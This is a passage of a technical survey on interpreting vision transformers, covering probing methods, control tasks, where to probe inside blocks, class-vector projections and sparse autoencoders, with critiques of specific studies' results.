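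In the dog-and-grass case, the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the module, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit. It is 0 before the module because the logistic regression with the lowest cross-entropy gives every photograph a probability of 50%. Xu and colleagues compare such gains to decrypting a message, which greatly increases the information available to observers with limited computing power but adds none for an observer with unlimited computing power.

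A low score is therefore poor evidence that information is missing. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, trained two kinds of linear readout on a ViT-B/16. From the first layer to the last, classification accuracy from the CLS token rose by 34 points, while a linear decoder's score for recovering the original patch embeddings from the patch tokens fell from 0.127 to 0.085, where 1 is perfect. However, the nonlinear inverse network of Rathjens and colleagues rebuilt recognisable photographs from the last block of a ViT-B/16.

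### Controls

A linear probe can score surprisingly well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before any training, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. To find out what training contributed, a researcher can run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights.

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet-21k and the same network with random weights. One set of probes predicted whether an object boundary crosses a patch, and another predicted a patch's mean distance from the camera in indoor photographs. At layer 8, the linear probe's average depth error was 87.5 cm with trained weights and 112.2 cm with random ones. Sanghavi suggests that the random network's position embeddings help the probe estimate depth, since things near the bottom of an indoor photograph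 tend to be closer.

The control has to cover every layer because untrained blocks can also raise the boundary scores. These scores are average precision, which is 1 for a perfect probe and about 0.34 for guessing. Sanghavi calls the random network's scores flat, but they rose from 0.39 at the embedding to 0.60 after three untrained blocks. In the trained network, they rose from 0.46 to 0.82. Someone who looked only at the trained network would credit training with the whole rise, although the random blocks produced a gain more than half as large.

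Random weights do not reveal how much of the work the probe does itself. For that purpose, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a second task with meaningless labels. They were predicting parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed on new sentences only by identifying the word and having memorised its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

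selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real score only to 97.2%. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

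Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes for part of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that the probe can then use a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control for language models that gives every position one fixed random label. The same control would apply to image patches, which have positions but no vocabulary. In a ViT-B/16, each of the 196 grid positions would keep its label across all photographs. Even a linear probe could learn these labels well if the tokens encode position clearly, because 196 points are few for a space of 768 dimensions.

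Suppose a researcher uses this control for a task with four kinds of patch, where guessing gives 25%:

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 40 |

Layer A has the higher score, but the probe scores only 5 points lower there with meaningless labels. Its 80% could come largely from memorising which label usually appears at each position, such as sky at the top and floor at the bottom. At layer B the probe can hardly memorise positions at all, so its 70% must come mostly from something else that the tokens encode about the patches. Layer B's lower score is therefore better evidence of what its layer encodes. More than 5 points of layer A's score may still come from such information, because a probe that could memorise positions may not have done so.

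*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes an MLP probe that scored high but still below its control. The probe, for the colours of objects in a language model, had the right answer among its top ten predictions 82% of the time, while the control reached 88%.

The control labels must follow a rule that also applies to new examples. No probe, however large, can predict randomly shuffled labels on new images, yet *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) cites poor accuracy on such labels as support for its method of probing a vision-language model's visual activations. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) states this limitation for its own four-class control. Accuracy on that control stayed at about 25% at every layer, so subtracting it from the real score only subtracts chance.

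A better control for depth would shuffle the true values between photographs while keeping each value at the same grid position. A probe trained on these labels could learn the typical depth at each position but nothing about the room in a particular photograph.

Selectivity also has a weakness, because a high control score may come from the layer rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% on a control task, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the activations already contained information that helped with the random labels. In the example above, layer A might encode position very clearly. That would still weaken the evidence about kinds of patch, even though the probe would not be the cause.

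### Linear or nonlinear?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They hold that probing should estimate mutual information, for which any probe gives a lower bound:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's expected cross-entropy)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing h. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best one they can find. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the layer encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from h only if h contains the information.

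The argument is sound, but it makes probing nearly useless for comparing layers. For example, the probe for layer 3 of a ViT could be blocks 4 to 12 with a classifier on top. With probes this strong, layer 3 can never do worse than layer 12, and the raw pixels can never do worse than either. Pimentel and colleagues similarly conclude that the activations of BERT, a language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They add that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information is one such definition, as long as the researcher states which family of probes it refers to.

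A linear probe is therefore better suited to testing what can be read linearly from a layer, and a stronger probe, such as an MLP, to testing what information is present. Using both might reveal information that is present but not linearly readable. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this for grammatical links between words, where MLP probes remained more accurate than linear ones even after tuning for selectivity. A result in which the linear probe is more accurate is harder to interpret.

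Sanghavi obtained that result for depth. The linear probe had 769 parameters and the MLP, with 256 hidden units, had about 197,000. These are their average errors on test photographs, in centimetres:

| Layer | Trained ViT, linear | Trained ViT, MLP | Random ViT, linear | Random ViT, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 112.7 | 111.0 | 119.5 | 112.3 |
| 4 | 88.7 | 100.7 | 111.2 | 112.9 |
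| 6 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 109.4 | 121.0 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 94.7 | 112.2 | 123.3 |
| 12 | 99.2 | 126.1 | 109.1 | 116.7 |

Sanghavi plausibly concludes that the MLP overfits, but the further conclusion that depth occupies a clean linear subspace doesn't follow. An MLP can reproduce any linear probe. With the common activation max(0, z), two hidden units are enough, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. The best possible MLP is therefore at least as good as the best linear probe, however the layer encodes depth. If the MLP does worse on the test set, the fitting has gone wrong, possibly through overfitting or poorly chosen training settings.

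Overfitting alone could explain why the MLP probe does worse than the linear probe. The training set has 132,300 patches, but they come from only 675 photographs, and patches from the same room are far from independent. Sanghavi stopped training when the error on 120 validation photographs no longer improved, which limits overfitting but doesn't rule it out. The best evidence for overfitting is that the MLP also does worse from layer 4 onwards on the random network, which has no learned representation of depth. Both probes also used the same learning rate and weight penalty, which may have suited the smaller linear probe better. A fairer test would tune the MLP separately, try far fewer hidden units, and check whether the gap closes with more photographs.

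The linear probe beats its random-weight control by a wide margin in the middle layers, so a good deal of information about depth can be read linearly from them. The comparison does not show how much more a well-fitted nonlinear probe could recover.

Sanghavi's other argument for a linear code is an ablation that removes from every activation its component along the probe's direction. With ŵ for w scaled to length 1,

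h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Removing the probe's direction w raised its error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, whereas removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But once w is removed, w·h′ is zero for every patch, where h′ is the patch's remaining activation, so the probe outputs its constant b whatever the photograph shows. Any useful probe would get worse in this way, even if the same information also lay along many other directions. Sanghavi concedes that the test is partly circular, but still takes it to show that information about depth is concentrated in one direction.

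The ablation can't show whether the ViT encodes depth along one direction or many until someone trains a new depth probe on the ablated activations h′. If an activation stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), a probe may use only the first copy, and deleting that copy leaves the second intact. Jiang trained new probes after ablation in small sequence models, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and they regained the original accuracy in every case tested.

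## What have probes found at each depth?

In a ViT trained to classify images, probes usually identify the classes it learned best from the last block. The best layer is often earlier when the probe targets other properties, the images are unfamiliar, or the model was trained with a different objective. Early studies mostly missed this because they probed for familiar image classes.

### Image classes in ViTs and ResNets

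Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, probed the layers of several ViTs and two ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images. Each probe learned to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 10 labelled examples per class. The scores therefore depend on how easily a linear classifier can learn the classes from few examples, as well as on whether it can separate them at all.

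Probes on the middle layers of the larger ViTs were much more accurate than probes on ResNet layers at the same relative depth. Early ResNet layers have fewer channels, which could put their probes at a disadvantage, so Raghu and colleagues gave those probes several neighbouring positions to make up the width, but this made very little difference. Pretraining data mattered far more. Large and Huge ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M scored about 30 points higher than those trained only on ImageNet, and the advantage was already clear in the middle layers.

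How a network classifies images affects which tokens hold class information. Raghu and colleagues trained one ViT-B/32 with a CLS token and another that classifies from the average of its patch tokens, then fitted probes to single patch tokens. In the averaging network, a probe on one patch token from the last layer was about as accurate as a probe on all the tokens pooled. In the CLS network, probes on single patch tokens did poorly even in late layers. Much of this difference is probably because the averaging network's classifier uses every patch token from the last block, while the CLS network's classifier uses only the CLS token.

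Raghu and colleagues suggest that patch tokens in a CLS network continue to correspond to their own positions in the image. This fits the inversion experiment in which noise in one patch token damaged only the corresponding square. However, Raghu and colleagues averaged their scores over tokens, which would hide exceptions such as the few background tokens in which large ViTs seem to store global information.

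They also compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, CKA makes a table of the dot products between the centred activations of every pair of images in a set. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two layers' tables. The score is 1 if both layers arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

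By this measure, the early and late layers of a ViT are similar, while those of a ResNet fall into distinct stages. The lower half of a ResNet resembles roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the last third of the ViT has no close match in the ResNet. Much of the similarity within a ViT comes from its skip connections, which add each module's output to the tokens instead of replacing them. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block hardly resembled the layers after it.

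Probes can score differently on two layers even when the layers have a high CKA score. The directions in which activations vary most dominate the dot products that CKA compares, but a probe can read a property from a direction in which activations vary little.

The residual stream also changes at different depths for different tokens. Raghu and colleagues compared the length of each token's vector in a ViT-B/16 with the length of what each module adds to it. In the first half of the network, the additions are relatively small for the CLS token and relatively large for the patch tokens, and in the second half this is reversed. Probes on the CLS token and on the patch tokens can therefore give quite different results at the same layer.

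Later researchers have tested probes on images unlike the training data, at points inside the blocks, and for properties other than class. In many of these tests, the last block's output is not the best place to probe.

### Eight places inside a block

Odonnat and colleagues probed the output of all eight operations in every block. In their single-network study, they probed the CLS token of a ViT-B on 11 datasets. In the larger follow-up, they probed the average of each network's patch tokens for 15 networks on 18 datasets, from flowers and pet breeds to satellite images, simple drawings and microscope images of cells. The networks were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, an image encoder trained with a decoder that generates image patches and text. They ranged from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and testing them took almost 90,000 probes.

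The table's two accuracy columns give the ViT-B's best score over all layers. The last column shows how often each place gave the best probe across the follow-up's 270 combinations of network and dataset.

| Place in the block | CIFAR-10 | Sketch | Best place, 15 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention | 91.9% | 32.4% | 6.3% |
| Attention output | 92.0% | 31.0% | 7.4% |
| Residual stream after attention | 92.2% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
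| Normalised input to feed-forward | 92.2% | 33.1% | 9.3% |
| Expanded vector, before the nonlinear function | 92.3% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Expanded vector, after the nonlinear function | 85.3% | 34.9% | 64.8% |
| Feed-forward output | 90.0% | 28.5% | 2.2% |
| Residual stream leaving the block | 92.1% | 33.0% | 5.9% |

The expanded vector after the nonlinear function wins most often, but it is a risky choice. In the ViT-B, it was best on 7 of 11 datasets, where it beat the block's output by an average of 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, Flowers and Pets, it was 5 to 7 points worse. Odonnat and colleagues therefore recommend the normalised input to the feed-forward module when a researcher can't tell how unfamiliar the images are to the network. The feed-forward output was the worst place on 8 of the 11 datasets. (They write "10 out of 12", which doesn't match their own table.)

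The follow-up also tested a fixed rule, which is always to probe the expanded vector in the last block. These are average accuracies over the 18 datasets for the 307-million-parameter version of each network:

| Network | Last block's output | Last block's expanded vector | Best place anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.5% |
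| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% |

Over all 15 networks, the fixed rule beat the last block's output in 63.7% of combinations. On the ViT-B, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.2% under the rule, although the expanded vectors of earlier blocks often did well. Probing the expanded vector at its best layer captured 78% of the possible gain on average, compared with 32% for the block's output at its best layer. Searching over layers but probing only the residual stream can therefore miss most of the possible gain.

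The "best place" figures are somewhat too high because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best place by its accuracy on the test images, and they acknowledge that the figures are upper bounds. A network with 12 to 40 blocks has 96 to 320 places to choose from, and some will score well by luck. With 2,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.7 points. Small gains on the smaller datasets may therefore mean little, but luck can't plausibly explain the largest gain, from 60.1% to 70.6% for the ViT-B on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise.

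In the follow-up, Odonnat and colleagues conclude that the expanded vector's extra width alone can't explain its success. The vector before the nonlinear function is equally wide, but it did worse than the block's output in all four large networks.

Their control is weaker than it looks. The vector before the nonlinear function is a = Ux + c, where x is the normalised input to the feed-forward module. A linear probe with weights v and constant b computes

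v·a + b = (Uᵀv)·x + (v·c + b)

which is just another linear probe on x. The extra coordinates therefore add nothing that a linear probe on the narrower vector couldn't already use. Only the nonlinear function creates new dimensions in that sense. A better control would expand x to the same width with random weights and apply the same nonlinear function, to show how much any nonlinear expansion helps.

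Averaging over patches may also favour the expanded vector. Suppose one unit responds to beaks, and a bird's beak fills two of 196 patches. Before the nonlinear function, negative values from the other 194 patches can cancel the two positive ones in the average. After the function, most of the negative values are close to zero, so the beak can still show up in the average. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the expanded vector also did better on most datasets in the ViT-B study, which used only the CLS token.

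### Images unlike the training data

Skean and colleagues (2025) found that, among vision networks, intermediate layers beat the last one only in a network that predicts an image piece by piece, and they attributed this to that kind of training. Odonnat and colleagues object that the vision tests used only ImageNet, which was part of the networks' pretraining data. They probed the block outputs of their ViT-B on less familiar images, before and after fine-tuning it on each dataset.

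Before fine-tuning, probes on the last block still classified photographs of flowers well. On small CIFAR-10 images with heavy speckle noise, probes were most accurate at the intermediate layers, and accuracy fell towards the last block. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose all the way to the last block. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between pretraining images and test images causes the decline in the later layers.

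The results before fine-tuning are good evidence that the best layer depends on the dataset, but the comparison with the fine-tuned network is weaker evidence about why. Fine-tuning trains the last block to produce the same labels that the probe predicts, so probes on that block should do best whatever caused the decline before fine-tuning. The ordering of the datasets by mismatch is also uncertain. Odonnat and colleagues used accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough measure of mismatch, and it ranged from 99.2% for the flowers to 89.6% for the speckled images. But heavy noise makes images harder to classify for any network, even one trained on similar images.

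The follow-up has a more controlled test, in which the researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with five kinds of damage at three strengths. As the damage grew, the best place to probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the last block's output increased. The labels and the probes' training images stayed the same, so the change must come from the damage. However, the test measures only whether a probe fitted to clean images still works on damaged ones. A late layer might still separate the classes of damaged images along different directions, which a new probe fitted to those images could find.

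Across the 18 datasets, harder datasets also gained more from probing at the best place, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Odonnat and colleagues define difficulty as the average error of probes on the last block's output, so part of this correlation is built in. If that probe already classifies 99.6% of flowers correctly, no other place can improve on it by more than 0.4 points. Quickdraw, a dataset of simple drawings, is a better illustration. The four large networks gained between 4 and 8 points on it, and intermediate layers clearly beat the last one in all four.

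Networks that had seen more data in pretraining gained less from probing at the best place. It reduced the error by 15.7% for the ViTs, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 and 7.6% for DINOv3, listed from fewest pretraining tokens to most. Odonnat and colleagues caution that the families differ in many other ways. For example, DINOv2 and DINOv3 train their final patch tokens directly, while the ViT's classifier ignores them. Because the study averaged the patch tokens, the ViT's large gains may be partly due to an unusually poor starting point.

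### Edges and depth

The probes described so far predicted image classes. Sanghavi probed a supervised ViT-B/16 for object boundaries and depth, showing how these properties change from layer to layer. The boundary images came from BSDS500, where several people had outlined the objects in each photograph. A patch counted as a boundary patch if most of them had drawn an outline through it. The depth images were indoor scenes from NYU Depth V2.

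F1 combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of real boundaries that the probe finds, and 1 is perfect.

| Layer | Boundary F1, trained | Boundary F1, random | Average precision, trained | Depth error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.527 | 0.503 | 0.456 | 112.7 cm |
| 3 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.817 | 107.6 cm |
| 5 | 0.747 | 0.611 | 0.833 | 87.5 cm |
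| 6 | 0.747 | 0.594 | 0.832 | 87.8 cm |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.597 | 0.803 | 87.5 cm |
| 12 | 0.612 | 0.591 | 0.617 | 99.2 cm |

Sanghavi gives the best depth error as 0.0875, on a scale where 1 is ten metres, and calls it a 23% reduction from a random-weight baseline of about 0.107. Those two numbers give a smaller reduction:

(0.107 − 0.0875) / 0.107 ≈ 18%

Comparing the networks at layer 8, where the random network's error was 0.1122, gives 22%, and comparing the best layer of each gives 18%. Neither baseline gives 23%. The 22% figure is the better estimate of what training adds at layer 8.

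The peaks don't support Sanghavi's central claim, which is that probes predict boundaries best at layer 5 and depth best two to three layers later because depth requires information from across the whole image. The depth error is 0.0875 at both layer 5 and the layer where depth peaks, and the two layers differ only in the fourth decimal place of another error measure. With nonlinear probes, boundaries peak at layers 6 and 7 and depth at layer 6, so depth no longer peaks later.

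The same numbers better support a delay at the start. By layer 3, average precision for boundaries had made 96% of its rise from the embedding to its peak, while the depth error had made only 20% of its improvement. Most of the remaining improvement came in block 4. In this network, boundaries became linearly readable about one block before depth did. Tests on other networks and outdoor scenes would be needed to show whether this order is general.

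Boundaries and depth both become harder to read from the patch tokens in the last block. At layer 12, the trained network's boundary F1 is only 0.021 above the random network's. Sanghavi concludes that the last block discards geometry in favor of class information. But the classifier never uses the patch tokens that leave this block, so training doesn't directly shape what they contain. Training adjusts the block's weights for the CLS token, and the patch tokens may lose boundaries and depth as a side effect.

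Sanghavi also tested whether the network carries depth forward from block to block. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced each token's component along one layer's probe direction with the component from the other image. Probes at later layers measured how much of the change remained. A swap at layer 1 left 12% of the change one layer later. A swap at layer 8 left 76% one layer later and 18% at layer 12.

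Sanghavi interprets the decline to mean that each block partly recomputes depth. The decline could also arise if depth probes read different directions at different layers. Suppose a swap changes an activation by δ along the unit direction u, and the later blocks preserve that change. The output of a later probe with weights w then changes by δ(w·u), which is small if w and u are nearly perpendicular. Comparing the weights of probes from different layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

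### How the training objective moves the best layer

In a generatively trained transformer, the best layer for classification can be near the middle. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN*, converted each image into a sequence of 1,024 codes from a vocabulary of 8,192. They then pretrained a transformer, called VIM, without class labels to predict each code from the ones before it. A linear probe on the averaged tokens classified ImageNet images with 73.2% accuracy at block 15 of the 36-block model and 65.1% at block 10 of the 24-block model, both about 42% of the way through.

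This is likely because the last blocks of VIM have to prepare a prediction of the next code, which describes only a small piece of the image. The information that the image shows a dog helps with that prediction, but the last block has to convert it into much more local information.

Results for AIMv2 suggest that what matters is which part of the model does the generating. Its image encoder passes its output to a separate decoder, which predicts the patches and the text, so the encoder doesn't have to convert its own final tokens into predictions of small pieces. On 7 of the 18 datasets, the expanded vector in the large encoder's last block matched the best accuracy that Odonnat and colleagues found anywhere in that encoder. The comparison with VIM isn't controlled, however, since AIMv2 also learned from text and from far more images.

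Networks that learn by matching images with texts can also have their most useful activations before the final layer. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that this training alone can produce activations that work well for tasks as different as answering questions about documents, detecting objects and estimating depth, but that these activations are in the intermediate layers. Many of these tests attach much more than a linear probe to the encoder, such as a language model with 8 billion parameters for question answering. The results show which layers are most useful to a larger system, and a linear probe might rank the layers differently.

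The matching objective may explain this, because it only requires the final vector to distinguish an image's own text from other texts, and few captions include how far away each object is. The network may still compute such details in earlier layers, where a depth estimator can use them.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained without labels or text. The DINOv3 paper reports that classification improves smoothly towards the model's last layers, and the follow-up study by Odonnat and colleagues found the same for familiar photographs. In the large DINOv3 model, the best location beat the last block's output by at most 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers and Pets, but by 7 points on Quickdraw. The training objective therefore doesn't determine a single best layer, even within one network.

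### Reading tokens with the model's own class vectors

A classifier already contains a linear readout for its own classes. Its final layer has one vector w_c for each class c, and it scores the CLS token after the last block by

s_c = w_c · norm(h) + b_c

where b_c is a constant and norm is the final layer normalisation. A researcher can apply the same formula to any token after any block, since all of them have the same width. This requires no labels and no training. Vilas and colleagues (2023) used projections of this kind to study vision transformers.

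A trained probe is fitted to find whatever direction separates the classes at a given layer, while the projection tests whether the token already points in the direction that the final classifier uses. Suppose block 6 marks dogs along one direction, and a later block copies this information to a perpendicular direction that the classifier uses. At block 6, a trained probe could recognise the dogs perfectly, while the projection would do no better than guessing.

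When a trained probe does well at a layer but the projection does badly, the layer holds class information in a form that later blocks still have to convert. Someone who used the projection to test what is linearly readable would conclude that class information appears later than it does. A trained probe can also make the network's answer seem ready too early.

With enough labelled images, a trained probe should do at least as well as the projection on the same normalised activations, since it could learn the same class vectors. With few labels, it may do worse. Raghu and colleagues trained their probes on 10,000 images to distinguish 1,000 classes, which requires learning 768,000 weights for a ViT-B. The projection has nothing to fit, so it can't overfit a probe's training images.

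A low projection score is harder to interpret for patch tokens, because the classifier learned its class vectors from the CLS token alone and patch tokens may represent the same class along other directions. A high score is more informative, since the vectors were not fitted to patches. Projecting every patch token also maps where in the image the evidence for a class appears, whereas most class probes give one score for the whole image.

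The projection works only for classes in the network's own classifier, so it can't test a classifier for depth or object boundaries. DINOv2 has no class vectors until someone trains a classifier on top of it. CLIP's text vectors can serve a similar purpose, and Gandelsman and colleagues used them to describe what individual components add to the final image vector.

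## How does a sparse autoencoder break a layer into features?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns thousands of directions at once by reconstructing each activation from only a few of them.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths s, one for each SAE feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used the ReLU version:

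s = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Ds + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The vector b is a baseline that starts out as the average activation, and the constants in c shift the threshold at which each feature becomes active. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers, so the two matrices hold about 38 million weights, over 40% as many as ViT-B/16 has.

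Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the strengths towards zero, and λ sets its weight. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it gives the optimiser no gradient to follow.

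Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues prevented this by rescaling each direction to length 1 after every training step.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. Suppose an activation consists of a single direction at strength a, with b at zero. The loss is then (a − s)² + λs, which is lowest at

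s = a − λ/2

The SAE therefore underestimates every strength a little, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears altogether.

The TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

s = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Ds + b

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. The researcher chooses k directly, instead of trying values of λ until the number of active features looks right. The drawback is that every activation gets the same k, whether its patch shows plain sky or a crowded street.

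Two other versions let the number of active features vary without shrinking their strengths in the same way. A JumpReLU SAE sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A gated SAE uses one set of weights to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its strength. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on three image networks. The type of SAE made little difference to how well images could be classified from its features, though TopK did well at reconstructing activations of unfamiliar images.

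### A dictionary of three directions

A dictionary for activations of only two numbers shows how the parts work together. It has three directions, all of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each feature's strength is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Suppose also that b is zero and k is 1, so only the strongest feature is active.

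| Activation | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Reconstruction | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0% |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | (0.84, 1.12) | 2% |

The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 2.0 times d₃, so one feature rebuilds it perfectly. Using d₁ and d₂ together would be exact too, but their strengths add up to 2.8 instead of 2.0, so an L1 penalty would also favour d₃ alone.

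For the activation (1, 1), the reconstruction is 1.4 times d₃, which misses by (0.16, −0.12). The error's squared length is 0.04 and the activation's is 2, so 2% remains unexplained.

The explanation may be wrong even when the error is only 2%. Suppose d₁ stands for grass, d₂ for dogs and d₃ for tennis balls. A patch with a dog on grass could have the activation (1, 1), and the SAE would activate only the tennis ball feature.

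Allowing two active features makes this SAE worse. It keeps d₃ at 1.4 and either d₁ or d₂ at 1, which are tied, and leaves 36% or 64% unexplained. The chosen directions overlap, so adding them, each scaled by its dot product, counts the shared part twice. The SAE can't select the exact answer, d₁ and d₂ at 1 each, because d₃ has the largest dot product and is always kept.

Researchers therefore usually let the encoder learn its own weights, which can correct for much of the overlap. But the encoder still computes all the strengths in one pass and can't try different combinations. Slower methods pick one direction, subtract what it explains, and then look for the next. On (1, 1), such a method would pick d₃ first and then d₁ with a strength of 0.16, which leaves less than 1% unexplained.

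### Measuring the fit

The sparsity level of an SAE is the average number of features active per activation. Papers often call it L0. In a TopK SAE, it is k.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures what the reconstruction misses. With h̄ for the average activation, the usual definition is

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation gets 1.

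Kim and colleagues divide by ‖h‖² instead, without subtracting the average. They also standardise each activation by its own mean and spread, which doesn't remove what all the activations have in common. If the average activation made up half the total squared length, an SAE could reach 0.5 on this measure with no active features, by outputting only its baseline b.

This matters for comparing SAEs. Kim and colleagues accepted only SAEs with an FVU below 0.15. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal report in *CLIP ViT L scope* that their suite of eight published SAEs for a large CLIP model explains 64% to 76% of the variance, leaving 24% to 36% unexplained. They first standardised each coordinate over the batch, which does remove the average, so some of the difference may come from the measure.

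A dead feature is one that never becomes active over a long run of data. Dead features waste part of the dictionary, and in a TopK SAE they tend to stay dead, because a feature outside the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. Kim and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to revive them. It takes the error that the active features leave, ε = h − ĥ, and trains the 256 most promising dead features to rebuild it:

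loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32)‖ε − ε̂‖²

Here ε̂ is the dead features' reconstruction of the error.

In the CLIP suite, a feature counts as dead if it has been inactive for the last 10 million tokens, which is every token of about 39,000 images. At most 0.09% of the features in any layer were dead, or about 60 out of 65,536. This standard is lenient, since a feature that activates on just one of those tokens doesn't count as dead.

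### Matryoshka and archetypal SAEs

Sparsity can distort general features. Every poodle is a dog, so an SAE with separate "dog" and "poodle" features needs both for a poodle. It can activate only "poodle" if it adds the dog direction to the poodle direction. "Dog" then responds to all dogs except poodles, an effect called absorption. To counter this, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains nested dictionaries inside one SAE. The first m₁ features must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full set, and the loss sums the errors. If "dog" is in the smallest dictionary and "poodle" isn't, "dog" has to be active on poodles too. In a toy model with 20 features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, with general features inactive whenever their more specific versions were active. *Attribution-Guided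 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on a language model in which nesting substantially reduced absorption, but adds that it does not fully solve such problems.

Archetypal SAEs address another weakness of ordinary SAEs: two training runs on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere, including where no activation lies. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to one. In matrix form, the dictionary is WA, where the rows of A are activations and each row of W holds the weights for one direction. This ties the dictionary to the data and makes it more stable from run to run. The rule may also exclude correct directions, because if a concept never occurs without others, any average of real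 activations that contains it also contains some of those others. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from its average, and Fel and colleagues report that it reconstructs activations as well as the best ordinary SAEs while remaining stable.

### Choices for a vision transformer

The same equations can give quite different dictionaries, depending on the tokens, layers and images that a researcher chooses. Three sets of SAEs show the range:

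| | Stevens and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | CLIP and DINOv2, Base size | Supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, Base size | CLIP, Large size |
| Layers | Layer 11 of 12 | Every layer | 8 of 24 layers |
| Tokens | Patches | All | All |
| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet | 4.5 million from LAION-2B |
| SAE features | 24,576 | Chosen after a sweep | 65,536 |
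| Sparsity | L1 penalty | TopK, k chosen after a sweep | TopK, k = 32 |

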